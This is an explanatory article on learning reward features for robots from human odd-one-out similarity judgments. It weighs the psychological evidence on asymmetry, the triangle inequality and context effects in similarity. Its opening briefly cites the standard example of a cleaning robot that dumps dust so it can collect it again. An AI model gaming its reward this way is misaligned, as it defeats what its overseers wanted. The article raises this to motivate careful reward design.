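# Human similarity judgments as a basis for learned reward features

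## How are reward features learned from similarity judgments?

Similarity-based feature learning is a method from robotics for teaching an AI system which aspects of its behavior people care about. A person looks at a few behaviors and picks out the ones that are most alike. A neural network learns from many such answers to describe each behavior by a short list of numbers, and a second stage of training uses those numbers to learn how good each behavior is. The method relies on a geometric model in which similar behaviors lie close together and dissimilar ones far apart. Psychologists have disputed this model since the 1970s. People may judge A to be more like B than B is like A, and how alike a pair looks to them may depend on what else they are shown. These findings raise the question of whether similarity judgments are a sound basis for rewards.

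How reward features are learned matters because a system that maximizes a learned reward has no incentive to protect anything the reward leaves out. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng et al., 2023) recalls the standard example of a cleaning robot rewarded for the amount of dust it collects. The best policy under that reward is to dump dust on the floor and sweep it up again. The amount of dust collected is a sensible measure, but the reward doesn't penalize adding dust. If similarity judgments misrepresent what matters to people, a reward built on them could have the same kind of gap.

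### Rewards, features and preferences

When a robot arm carries a mug of coffee past a laptop, its complete movement is a trajectory, a sequence of states that each list the positions and orientations of the joints and nearby objects. A reward function R gives every trajectory a score, and the robot's planner searches for a trajectory with a high score. Most of the information in the states should not affect the score. For example, the laptop's owner cares how close the mug comes to the keyboard but probably doesn't care about the angle of the arm's elbow. The properties that the reward depends on, such as the mug's distance from the laptop, are its reward features.

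Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, work with a scene of just this sort. Their relevant features are the horizontal distances to the laptop and to a person, the height above the table, and how upright the cup stays. The reward is a weighted sum:

R(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₖφₖ(ξ)

Here ξ is a trajectory, φᵢ(ξ) is the sum of feature i over the trajectory's states, and wᵢ is the feature's weight. The sign of the weight on distance from the laptop determines whether the arm stays far from the laptop (positive) or close to it (negative).

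People can rarely state such weights as numbers, so researchers often infer them from preference queries, which show two trajectories and ask which one the person prefers. To get from answers to a reward they need a model of how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(person prefers A to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

The probability that the person chooses A depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 0.5 when the rewards are equal, 0.73 when A's reward is higher by 1, and 0.95 when it is higher by 3. Training then searches for the reward function that makes the recorded answers most probable. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) applies the same model to responses written by a language model, so its use is not limited to robots. The model normally assumes that the person attends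 to every feature in the reward. Merker and colleagues relax this assumption by adding a factor for each feature that switches it off when the person was not attending to it.

All this requires a set of features to put weights on. Designers can write the features by hand, but they cannot foresee everything a user will care about. If they instead skip features and learn the reward directly from raw states, the data fit too many different reward functions. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) describe a person who demonstrates keeping a cup away from a laptop. From one demonstration, the robot could equally well infer that the person likes upright cups or curved paths.

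An embedding is a learned map φ from trajectories to short vectors, whose coordinates serve as the reward features. Nobody has to name the features in advance, and the reward depends on only a few numbers. The hard part becomes choosing the data from which to learn the map.

### What makes something a distance

Similarity judgments are one such source, and the standard way to use them is to treat dissimilarity as distance. In mathematics a distance function d is a metric if it satisfies three axioms for all items a, b and c:

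- Only an item and itself are at distance zero: d(a, b) ≥ 0, and d(a, b) = 0 exactly when a = b.
- Symmetry, meaning that the distance is the same in both directions: d(a, b) = d(b, a).
- The triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third item is never shorter than the direct way: d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c).

In *Features of Similarity*, the psychologist Tversky (1977) argues against geometric models and uses a slightly weaker first axiom, which he calls minimality: d(a, b) ≥ d(a, a) = 0. This weaker form fits embeddings better. Euclidean (straight-line) distance is a metric on vectors, but an embedding may map two different trajectories to the same vector, making the distance between them zero. Such overlap is often desirable for reward learning, since two movements that differ only at the elbow should count as the same. Symmetry and the triangle inequality hold for Euclidean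 distances between embeddings whatever the network has learned.

### From three trajectories to a reward

*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning, a method built around these distances. Training begins with a query in which a person watches three trajectories and picks the two most similar, leaving the odd one out. No trajectory serves as the reference. *SIRL* avoids the simpler question "are these two similar?" because it requires the person to settle on a threshold, and people are better at relative judgments than at absolute ones.

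Each answer yields a pair P₁ and P₂, which the person put together, and a trajectory N, which the person left out. The distance between any two trajectories is the squared Euclidean distance between their embeddings:

d(ξ₁, ξ₂) = ‖φ(ξ₁) − φ(ξ₂)‖²

The squared distance is not a metric, because it violates the triangle inequality. For points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. Squaring never changes which of two pairs is closer, though, so the model can reproduce only the orderings that Euclidean distances could.

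The training objective is a triplet loss. For an anchor A, a positive example P that should lie near it and a negative example N that should lie farther off, it is

L(A, P, N) = max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0)

where α is a margin. The loss is zero once N is farther from the anchor than P is by at least α. An odd-one-out answer does not say which of the two similar trajectories is the anchor, so Bobu and colleagues use both in turn and add the results: L(P₁, P₂, N) + L(P₂, P₁, N). The sum vanishes exactly when the chosen pair is closer together than either of the other two pairs, by the margin or more. Whether N lies nearer to P₁ or to P₂ is left free. The margin also rules out a trivial solution. A network that sent every trajectory to the same point would make all distances zero, and without a margin it would have a perfect score. With one, it pays 2α on every query.

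In a made-up query, trajectory 1 swings to the left of a laptop, trajectory 2 swings to the right, and trajectory 3 passes over the keyboard. The person judges 1 and 2 to be the most similar pair. Suppose the margin is 1 and, early in training, the network places the trajectories at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 1) in a two-dimensional embedding. Trajectory 2 is then closer to 3 than to 1, which contradicts the person's answer.

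With trajectory 1 as the anchor, the loss is max(4 − 10 + 1, 0) = 0. With trajectory 2 as the anchor, it is max(4 − 2 + 1, 0) = 3. The total loss is therefore 3, all of it from the second anchor. If the three points can move freely, one step of gradient descent with step size 0.1 moves them to (0.4, 0), (1.4, −0.2) and (3.2, 1.2).

| | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| d(1, 2), the chosen pair | 4 | 1.04 |
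| d(1, 3) | 10 | 9.28 |
| d(2, 3) | 2 | 5.20 |
| Loss with 1 as anchor | 0 | 0 |
| Loss with 2 as anchor | 3 | 0 |

In real training, the points that represent trajectories cannot move independently, because the gradient changes the weights of the network that produces them all. One answer therefore also moves the points for trajectories that nobody has compared, hopefully in the right direction. In the larger of SIRL's two simulated environments, a trajectory has 21 states of 97 numbers each, and the network compresses these 2,037 numbers to six.

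None of the embedding's six coordinates needs to correspond to anything a person could name. The loss depends only on distances between points in the embedding, and rotating the whole embedding doesn't change them. Distance to the laptop may therefore be spread over several coordinates, and the reward model has to recover it from them.

After this stage, SIRL freezes the embedding. The same person or someone else then answers preference queries, and a second network learns a reward R(φ(ξ)) from the answers through the Bradley-Terry model. If the embedding above is final and the reward is minus its first coordinate, the three trajectories have rewards of −0.4, −1.4 and −3.2, and the model predicts that the person prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 3 with probability 0.94. For someone who wants the mug near the laptop, the reward's sign and the predicted preference reverse, but the embedding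 stays the same. SIRL is designed for this reuse, so that one group's similarity answers can serve many users and tasks, with only a new reward to learn for each.

### Why not ask about preferences from the start?

Preference answers already contain information about features, and a network can learn an embedding and a reward from them together. Bobu and colleagues object that a preference is specific to a task. An owner may want a mug kept away from the laptop one day, for fear of a spill, and close to it another day, when the mug holds only an espresso and the owner wants the rest of the table clear. If laptop distance does not matter in a task, its weight is zero, it drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula, and no number of preference answers for that task will reveal it. A similarity query is not tied to a task, and Bobu and colleagues expect people to answer it from a general sense of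 what matters across the range of tasks they have in mind. In simulation, embeddings trained on similarity answers predicted the true features better than embeddings trained on preferences.

Work on preference-based features gives this argument some support. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) started from four hand-written features of driving and had a neural network learn a fifth from each person's preferences. They collected 100 answers from each of 15 licensed drivers, and the added feature improved predictions by 2% to 21% for all but one driver. So a model can learn features from preferences, at least when it is used for the same person doing the same task. Learning features that transfer to other people is harder. Barreto and colleagues learned features from many simulated raters, froze the features, and fitted new weights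 for each new user, which worked with as few as 30 ranked examples. When the training ignored which rater gave which answer, refitting the weights brought no gain over a model without personalization. We would expect this if features learned from a single pooled reward hold little beyond what that reward needed.

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) instead has a person teach the features one at a time, using feature traces. To teach distance from the laptop, the person places the robot's arm directly above the laptop and moves it outward until the distance feels comfortable. The feature should weaken with every step, so each pair of states in the trace is a labeled comparison, and a trace of 21 states yields 210 comparisons. A network learns the feature from these comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula, with the feature's value in place of the reward.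 The learned feature has a known meaning, unlike a coordinate of a SIRL embedding. But unlike similarity queries, feature traces require the person to isolate the feature and then demonstrate it. That is easy for distance from an object but, as Bobu and colleagues concede, harder for something like slowing down near objects.

Similarity judgments also have practical drawbacks. People who want to adjust a robot to their taste get nothing directly from sorting triplets, and Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, doubt that such users have much motivation to do it. Their alternative keeps SIRL's two-anchor loss but takes the triplets from behaviors that users tried out or passed over while customizing a robot. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) notes that earlier work of this kind had not scaled to camera images and relied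 instead on hand-defined features or low-dimensional states such as positions. Better interfaces or larger networks might overcome these drawbacks.

The psychological objection is more fundamental because it concerns the premise that features can be inferred from similarity judgments. Bobu and colleagues write that two behaviors will be similar "if and only if their representations are similar", where a representation consists of the features that matter to the person. Each direction of this claim justifies one half of the loss. The loss pulls the chosen pair together, which is justified if behaviors that look similar always have similar features. It also pushes away the trajectory that people set apart, which is justified if behaviors with similar features always look similar, because that trajectory must then differ in some feature that matters.

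Similarity judgments can also mislead the embedding in either of two ways. A person may judge a trajectory to be different because of an odd loop in its path that is irrelevant to any reward, which adds a useless feature to the embedding. Or a person may judge two trajectories to be similar because they match in every conspicuous respect, even though they differ in one that matters to the reward. The second error seems worse. If the embedding represents both trajectories identically, the reward model has to give them the same score, and no later preference data can separate them while the embedding stays frozen.

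To answer an odd-one-out query, a person must also compare the likeness of three pairs of trajectories, so the method has to assume that the closer two representations are, the more similar the behaviors are. SIRL's simulated person meets this assumption by construction, because the program computes the true features of all three trajectories and picks the two that are closest. Real participants found the choice less straightforward, and some reported trouble trading off one feature against another. Psychological evidence also casts doubt on the assumption. It requires judged similarity to behave like a distance, which is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, but Tversky concluded that for human judgments symmetry is "apparently false" and the triangle inequality "hardly compelling".

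## Is human similarity asymmetric, and does it violate the triangle inequality?

Tversky proposed replacing distance models of similarity with a theory in which people compare features, which predicts when similarity should be asymmetric. Later experimenters have had trouble reproducing the best-known asymmetries. The evidence against the triangle inequality is stronger, but what it rules out depends on how people's judgments relate to distances.

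### The contrast model

In Tversky's contrast model, a person compares two objects by matching their features. A feature may be a part, such as a wheel, or something more abstract, such as complexity. If A is the set of features of object a, and B is the set of features of object b, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

Here A ∩ B contains the features that a and b share, A − B the features that only a has, and B − A the features that only b has. The function f gives the salience of a set of features, which depends on factors such as their intensity and familiarity. The nonnegative weights θ, α and β determine how much each of the three sets counts. Similarity therefore rises with the features the objects share and falls with the features that only one of them has.

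The model reduces to a distance when θ is 0 and α and β are both 1. The dissimilarity of two objects is then the total salience of the features on which they differ. This total is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality as long as the salience of separate features adds up. Other weights allow asymmetry. In the statement "a is like b", a is the subject and b is the referent. Tversky's focusing hypothesis is that people attend more to the subject, so its distinctive features weigh more heavily (α > β).

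Subtracting the two directions shows what asymmetry requires. The shared features are the same either way and cancel, which leaves

S(a, b) − S(b, a) = (α − β)(f(B − A) − f(A − B))

If salience adds up, the second bracket equals f(B) − f(A), because the shared features contribute equally to both. So

S(a, b) − S(b, a) = (α − β)(f(B) − f(A))

The product is zero if either bracket is zero, so an asymmetry needs both a directional question and two items of unequal salience. A directional question, such as "How similar is a to b?", makes people weight the subject and referent differently. Tversky expects α and β to be equal for a non-directional question, such as "How similar are a and b to each other?" When the question is directional and α > β, the less salient item is more similar to the more salient one than the other way round.

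Tversky and Gati (1978), in *Studies of Similarity*, illustrate this with a toy train, most of whose features a real train shares. Suppose the toy has three features, the real train has all of these and three more, and each feature has a salience of 1. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2,

S(toy, real) = 3 − 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 3 = 2.4

S(real, toy) = 3 − 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 0 = 0.6

The real train's three extra features lower the similarity a lot when the real train is the subject and only a little when it is the referent. If α and β are both 0.5, the similarity is 1.5 in either direction.

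The idea that people match features has some direct support. Tversky had 48 people rate the similarity of all 66 pairs of 12 vehicles, and 40 other people list the vehicles' features. Across the pairs, rated similarity correlated at 0.68 with the number of shared features and at −0.36 with the number of distinctive ones. But the model could fit an asymmetry in either direction if α could be larger or smaller than β and experimenters could decide afterwards which item was more salient. A real test therefore has to assume the focusing hypothesis and measure salience separately.

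### Experiments on asymmetry

Tversky's best-known test meets both conditions. He used 21 pairs of countries, each with one country more prominent than the other, such as the USA and Mexico, and checked the prominence with a separate group. All the participants were Israeli students. He asked 69 of them to choose between "country a is similar to country b" and the reverse. For each pair, most chose the statement with the less prominent country as the subject. 66 of the 69 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" over the reverse.

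Two groups of 77 students then rated the similarity of the same pairs on a 20-point scale, with the countries in opposite orders. On average they gave higher ratings when the less prominent country was the subject, as the model predicts. However, the difference, which Tversky and Gati put at 0.42 points, was much less striking than the preference for one phrasing. Some pairs showed the opposite effect. For example, students rated West Germany as slightly more similar to Austria than Austria to West Germany. Two groups of 67 students who rated geometric figures also gave higher ratings, on average, when the less salient figure was the subject.

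Habits in using a rating scale cannot explain asymmetries in how often people mistake one item for another. Tversky and Yoav Cohen flashed pairs of block letters, each for about a millisecond, and 32 people pressed a key to indicate whether the two letters were identical. Participants knew one letter, the standard, in advance. In 19 pairs one letter contained the other, as E contains F. People mistook the smaller letter for the larger standard 17.1% of the time, and the larger letter for the smaller standard 12.4%.

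Confusions between Morse code signals are also clearly asymmetric. In an experiment Rothkopf published in 1957, 598 people listened to pairs of signals and judged whether they were the same. Tversky reanalyzed the 555 comparisons between signals of different lengths. In 336 of them, people confused the signals more often when the shorter one came first, and in 181 they did so more often when the longer one came first. The average difference was 3.3 percentage points, and in a later experiment by Wish with other signals it was 5.9. This asymmetry is weaker evidence for the contrast model because nothing in the task made either signal the referent. Tversky inferred from the result itself that listeners compare the first signal with the second.

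Rosch, who studied the role of prototypes in categories, found asymmetry with another method. She fixed one item on a board and had people place a second item at a distance that matched how different the two felt. People put off-red closer to a fixed pure red than they put pure red to a fixed off-red, and they showed the same kind of asymmetry with numbers and the angles of lines. Tversky still did not reject symmetry entirely, writing that it holds in many contexts and is "a useful approximation" in many others.

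In *Asymmetries of comparison*, Aguilar and Medin (1999) tried to extend the country result but could not reproduce it. In their first experiment, 84 American students rated the similarity of pairs of animals and countries on a nine-point scale. Other participants had agreed strongly on which member of each pair was larger, more populous or more ferocious, so the members did differ in prominence. The ratings barely changed with the direction of comparison, even for five pairs from Tversky's list. Specifying the dimension, as in "How similar is North Korea to China with respect to size?", made no difference.

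Aguilar and Medin's second experiment is the most informative about where Tversky's account fails. In it, 261 students rated 30 pairs of words, and some also listed the features they had thought of. For similarity judgments, they listed more distinctive features for the subject than for the referent, an average of 57.1 against 51.1. People seemed to focus on the subject, as Tversky had supposed, but this did not make their ratings more asymmetric. Tversky and Gati had measured salience by asking which item was more prominent and which phrasing sounded better. The two measures agreed almost perfectly in their data but were nearly unrelated in Aguilar and Medin's.

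The ratings were asymmetric only in the third experiment, in which each person rated a pair and then immediately rated it again in reverse. The asymmetry was a quarter of a point, in the predicted direction for 9 of 12 pairs. This design makes the direction of the question hard to miss, but it may also make participants think they should give two different answers. Aguilar and Medin then repeated a 1996 experiment in which Catrambone, Beike and Niedenthal had found a small asymmetry between familiar and unfamiliar countries. In the repeat, the asymmetry shrank to less than a tenth of a point and was not statistically reliable.

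The largest test was part of *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), which repeated 28 psychological findings with samples from many places. For this test, 3,549 participants rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, again in one order or the other. The original effect size was 0.48 standard deviations. In the replication, it was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.04) when comparing each person's ratings, and −0.04, slightly in the opposite direction, when comparing the pairs of countries. None of the individual samples showed a significant asymmetry in the predicted direction. Another 3,582 people rated differences instead of similarities, and the order of the countries did not reliably affect their ratings either.

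The table gives the average rating when the less prominent item is the subject, minus the average when the more prominent item is the subject. The contrast model predicts a positive difference.

| Experiment | Scale | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Gati, countries | 1–20 | +0.42 |
| Aguilar and Medin, countries in a block | 1–9 | +0.09 |
| Aguilar and Medin, countries mixed with other pairs | 1–9 | −0.04 |
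| Aguilar and Medin, 30 word pairs, ratings only | 1–9 | −0.06 |
| Aguilar and Medin, both directions rated by each person | 1–9 | +0.25 |
| Klein and colleagues, countries | 1–20 | −0.01 |

The countries that Israeli students found prominent in the 1970s may not be prominent to people elsewhere forty years later, which could explain part of the failure in *Many Labs 2*. It does not explain Aguilar and Medin's results, because they measured prominence again. The country ratings are therefore poor evidence that similarity is asymmetric, although they are the usual example.

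Neither replication covers the confusion experiments, which remain the better evidence. In those experiments, people saw or heard items one after the other and often mistook them for each other. That task is rather different from watching three robot movements and picking the two most alike.

A more recent experiment comes closer to that situation. In *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments*, Victor, Aguilar and Waraich (2023) had four people rank black-and-white textures, eight at a time, by their similarity to a reference texture. Each person's rankings yielded 28,000 comparisons of the form "x is more similar to r than y is". Victor and colleagues looked for combinations of choices that no symmetric dissimilarity could produce. After allowing for noise in the answers, they usually found that more than 90% of the probability lay on combinations compatible with symmetry. The experiment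 was small, and one participant was an author. The textures were also chosen to test for tree-like structure, so they may not have differed much in salience. Still, the results show no sign of a large asymmetry when people rank items against a fixed reference.

### Why the triangle inequality is hard to refute

In 1977, Tversky argued against the triangle inequality with an example adapted from William James. Jamaica was similar to Cuba because they were neighbors, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all. The distance from Jamaica to Russia thus seems greater than the sum of the distances from Jamaica to Cuba and from Cuba to Russia, which the triangle inequality does not allow.

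Tversky presented this only as a reason for doubt, because ratings alone cannot readily refute the triangle inequality. If a person rates the dissimilarity of Jamaica and Cuba as 2, that of Cuba and Russia as 3, and that of Jamaica and Russia as 9, the inequality fails because 2 + 3 is less than 9. Adding 4 to every rating gives 6, 7 and 13, and the inequality then holds because 6 + 7 = 13. The order of the ratings and the differences between them stay the same. Adding a large enough constant can always remove a violation in this way, so testing the inequality requires an assumption that fixes the scale.

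Tversky and Gati (1982), in *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, used segmental additivity, the assumption that distances along a line add up. In a made-up set of plant drawings, pots and leaves each come in small, medium and large:

- Drawing a has a small pot and small leaves.
- Drawing b has a large pot and small leaves.
- Drawing c has a large pot and large leaves.
- Drawing e has a medium pot and medium leaves.

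Additivity means that the distance from a small pot to a large one equals the distance from small to medium plus that from medium to large. Suppose also that the size of the leaves does not affect these distances, and that the same holds for leaves and pots the other way round. By the triangle inequality, going from a to e can cost no more than changing the pot by one size and then the leaves by one size. Going from e to c can cost no more than the remaining two changes. All four changes together are exactly what the route through b costs, because it changes the pot by two sizes and then the leaves by two sizes. Therefore

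d(a, e) + d(e, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c)

A ranking of pairs by how different people find them can be enough to contradict this inequality. If people find a and e more different than a and b, and e and c more different than b and c, then the two differences involving e must add up to more than the two involving b. Adding a constant no longer helps, because it would destroy additivity.

Tversky and Gati predicted judgments of this kind. According to their coincidence hypothesis, two objects that differ in two attributes seem more dissimilar than one would predict from their differences in each attribute. They tested it with house plants, parallelograms, schematic faces and histograms, all with attributes that people can easily attend to one at a time. Judgments of similarity and dissimilarity, classifications, inferences and recognition errors all supported the hypothesis. The size of the effect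 depended in part on how separable the attributes were and how easily people could see the dimensions along which the pictures varied.

Strictly, these results refute only the combination of the triangle inequality and segmental additivity, which Tversky and Gati concluded "cannot be jointly satisfied" for separable attributes. One can keep the triangle inequality by giving up additivity, and a well-known law of similarity leads in this direction.

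### Shepard's law and a test with ratings

The psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 that similarity falls off exponentially with distance:

Sim(a, b) = e^−d(a, b)

Two items at distance 0 have a similarity of 1, and each unit of distance multiplies the similarity by about 0.37. Shepard meant the law to describe generalization, which is how readily people or animals extend what they have learned about one thing to another.

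*Similarity, Kernels, and the Triangle Inequality* (Jäkel, Schölkopf and Wichmann, 2008) uses Shepard's law to answer Tversky and Gati. It shows that similarities of this form correspond to inner products between points in a vector space, often with very many dimensions. The distance between two points is D = √(2 − 2 Sim), which obeys the triangle inequality but never exceeds √2. These distances also don't add up along a line. If neighboring pot sizes are one unit apart on Shepard's scale, D is 1.124 from small to medium and from medium to large, but only 1.315 from small to large.

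This is enough to reproduce the coincidence effect in the plant drawings. Three points with these distances fit on a flat surface, so an embedding could use two coordinates for the pot and two more for the leaves. The three pot sizes then lie along a curve instead of a straight line. The Euclidean distance from a to b is 1.315, and the distance from a to e is √(1.124² + 1.124²), or about 1.59, so a and e are more different than a and b, as Tversky and Gati's hypothesis requires. When Victor and colleagues fitted a geometric model to their texture data, the textures along each dimension also formed gradual curves. A learned embedding can bend in the same way if it has enough dimensions, so the coincidence effect is more a problem for straight dimensions than for embeddings in general.

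Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, used Shepard's law for the opposite purpose, to look for violations. Put a minus sign in front of both sides of the triangle inequality, which reverses it, and take exponentials. The sum of distances turns into a product of similarities:

Sim(a, c) ≥ Sim(a, b) × Sim(b, c)

Yearsley and colleagues call this the multiplicative triangle inequality. To test it, they asked 431 people online to rate the similarity of pairs of items from 1 to 9, then rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a person gives Jamaica and Cuba a 7, Cuba and Russia a 6, and Jamaica and Russia a 3. The rescaled similarities are 0.75, 0.625 and 0.25. The product of the first two is 0.47, well above the third, so these ratings violate the inequality.

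People's ratings are noisy, so some violations will occur by chance. Yearsley and colleagues calculated that 25% of all possible combinations of three ratings violate the triangle inequality, and took this as the chance rate. They then tested, for each triplet of items, whether the share of participants who violated the inequality was significantly higher than 25%. It was for 4 of 19 triplets of countries and 10 of 21 triplets of other things. At the usual 5% significance level, about one triplet in each set should have passed by chance. One of the four country triplets was Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, for which 41% of participants violated the inequality. A majority of participants violated it for only two of the 40 triplets: razor, knife and fork (59%), and feather, fur and bear (54%).

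The country result is fragile. A rating of 1 for either of the similar pairs rescales to 0, which makes a violation impossible, so Yearsley and colleagues repeated the analysis without such ratings, which raised the chance rate to 33%. Significant violations then appeared in 14 of the 21 general triplets but only 3 of the 19 country triplets, and the country total no longer differed significantly from chance (p = 0.067).

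Yearsley and colleagues also chose all 40 triplets as likely to produce violations, because they expected two pairs to look similar and the third not to. They say their results don't show how often violations would occur in triplets picked at random. They cite a much lower rate from another study, at most 0.13%, but researchers calculated the similarities in that study from lists of features, so the rate may not apply to direct ratings.

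Even where violations are frequent, they depend on how one converts ratings into distances. In the example above, suppose that the top rating of 9 means a similarity of 0.5 instead of 1, since no two different countries are identical. This halves the three similarities to 0.375, 0.3125 and 0.125. The product of the first two is now 0.117, which is less than the third, so there is no violation. Halving every similarity adds the same amount to every distance, so it is equivalent to Tversky's added constant.

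The result also depends on the exponential curve. Some psychologists use a Gaussian curve instead, in which similarity is e^−d². The original ratings in the example then correspond to distances of 0.54, 0.69 and 1.18, which satisfy the triangle inequality because 0.54 + 0.69 = 1.23. Yearsley and colleagues reply that the Gaussian form suits items that people confuse even after long training, and that countries and cutlery are not such items. This defense is reasonable, but it means that their experiment tests the triangle inequality and Shepard's law together. For an embedding that compares squared distances, as SIRL's does, the Gaussian form is more natural.

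Many of the triplets with frequent violations have the same structure as James's example. A razor is like a knife because it is sharp, and a knife is like a fork because it is cutlery. People seem to change the basis of comparison from pair to pair, a kind of context effect. Krumhansl suggested in 1978 that people may compare some pairs on only a few of the relevant dimensions. Yearsley and colleagues object that her model doesn't specify when people do this or which dimensions they use. They prefer a model that uses probability rules from quantum theory, and they ran the experiment partly because violations would fit that model easily.

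The coincidence effect needs the fewest assumptions about rating scales of all these findings and has support from the widest range of tasks, though a curved embedding can accommodate it. The violations of the multiplicative inequality are convincing for some of the general triplets but doubtful for countries as a group, and the violations hold only if Shepard's law does. Asymmetry is small but fairly consistent when people confuse letters or signals. In similarity ratings, it is close to zero unless the same person rates both directions in a row.

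## How far does context change what people judge similar?

People may compare a razor with a knife by sharpness but a knife with a fork by use, so judged similarity can depend on more than the two items themselves. A context effect is a change in the judged similarity of two items when only their context changes. That context may be the purpose of the comparison, the other items in view, the range of items seen during a session, or whether people are asked about similarity or difference. All four matter to some degree, but the most famous effect, from the other items in view, is much smaller than the usual example suggests.

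### The stated purpose

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that calling two things similar means little until someone says in what respect. As Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) illustrate in *Respects for Similarity*, we learn almost nothing from hearing that John is similar to Bill until we are told that both are avid chess players.

Stating a purpose changes people's similarity judgments. Medin and colleagues cite a 1982 study by Barsalou in which people judged a snake and a raccoon much more similar as pets than when he gave no context. A single noun can change young children's judgments. When an experimenter called an object a "wug" and asked for another wug, children relied more on shape, and less on size or texture, than when the experimenter asked for another one without naming it.

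However, instructions do not fully determine which properties people compare. Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997), in *Similarity in context*, cite earlier experiments in which people kept attending to properties they were supposed to ignore. People also relied on overall similarity even when the instructions named the properties to compare.

If nobody states the purpose of a comparison, people have to infer what is relevant. Tversky thought this was fairly easy for countries or people, but harder for artificial figures that vary in properties such as color and shape. People sometimes judge such figures by only one property, or shift the weight between them. SIRL's queries deliberately state no purpose, and a robot's trajectories are probably more like the figures than like the countries.

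### The other items in view

Changing one option in a set can reverse which of the others people judge more similar to a target. Tversky asked people whether Sweden, Hungary or a third country was most similar to Austria. When the third country was Poland, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When it was Norway, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary.

Tversky explained this with the diagnosticity principle, by which a feature becomes more salient when it helps sort the items in view into groups. This makes items in the same group look more alike. In the first set, Poland goes naturally with Hungary, since both were communist at the time, which leaves Austria with Sweden. In the second, Norway replaces Poland and goes with Sweden, which leaves Austria with Hungary. When Tversky had other people sort the four countries in each set, 60% paired Austria with Sweden in the first and 96% paired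 it with Hungary in the second. Yearsley, Pothos and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnosticity*, object that this explanation may be circular, because people presumably group the countries by how similar they are in the first place.

The Austria example is also far from typical. Tversky tested 20 pairs of sets like these, with 35 people judging each version, and the average shift was 9 percentage points, compared with 35 for Sweden and 24 for Hungary. An experiment with drawings of faces also found a large effect. People chose which of three faces was most similar to a neutral one, and the options always included a frowning face and a smiling face. When the third face also smiled, 44% chose the frowning face. When the third face also frowned, only 12% chose the same frowning face.

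A simpler explanation for such shifts is that similar options split the vote. Suppose half of all people think Austria is most like a Scandinavian country. If Sweden is the only Scandinavian option, they all choose Sweden, but if Norway is there too, some of them choose Norway. Sweden then loses votes although nobody has changed their mind about how similar Sweden and Austria are.

Vote-splitting cannot explain all of Tversky's results, though. People who think Austria is more similar to Sweden than to Hungary should never choose Hungary when Sweden is available, so Sweden and Norway together should get at least the 49% that Sweden got when Poland was the third option. They got 40%. That shortfall is only about three people in a group of 35, so it could easily be chance. The shortfall was larger for the faces, where the two frowning faces together got 20%, compared with 44% for a single frowning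 face. With 50 people in each group, chance is a less likely explanation.

Having people rank all three options is a cleaner test. Someone who ranks Norway first must still put Sweden above or below Hungary, so Norway can't take votes from Sweden. Tversky wrote that his results held up when people ranked the options. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated both experiments with larger samples and a preregistered plan. Their participants first chose the most similar option, as in the original, and then ranked all three. The table gives the shift in the direction Tversky predicted, in percentage points. For choices, this is the average shift for the two options that appeared in both sets.

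| Items and participants | People | Shift in choices | Shift in rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, Dutch students | 254 | −2.8 | −2.9 |
| Faces, American online workers | 202 | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| Countries, Dutch students | 198 | 7.8 | −1.2 |
| Countries, American online workers | 201 | 4.4 | 1.2 |

Evers and Lakens report an average effect of 4.75% in the choice task. When they pooled the studies, the effect on choices was small but statistically reliable, at 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.43). The effect on rankings was 0.09 (−0.07 to 0.25), which is compatible with no effect. In the American sample that saw the faces, however, ranking hardly reduced the shift. Evers and Lakens could not say whether this result was a false positive or whether the effect appears under some unknown condition.

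The Dutch result for faces poses another problem for Tversky's explanation. About four in five Dutch students sorted the faces into the groups he had predicted, but the similarity judgments of other Dutch students did not follow those groups. Grouping alone is apparently not enough to change which face looks most similar.

Goldstone and colleagues dealt with vote-splitting differently, by making the third option so poor that people chose it less than 1% of the time. In one set, face A had the same eyes as the target face and face C had the same mouth. When the third face also had the target's eyes, 48.5% of choices went to A and 50.8% to C. This fits the idea that a feature counts for less when more of the options share it. But when A and the third face shared a mouth that the target lacked, people chose A slightly more often than C, by 50.2% to 49.0%. Tversky's account predicts the opposite,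 because A and the third face should now form a group. Goldstone and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to whichever feature takes more different values in the display. The shifts, measured with 88 people in this experiment and 62 in a repeat, were real but tiny, between 1 and 2.5 points.

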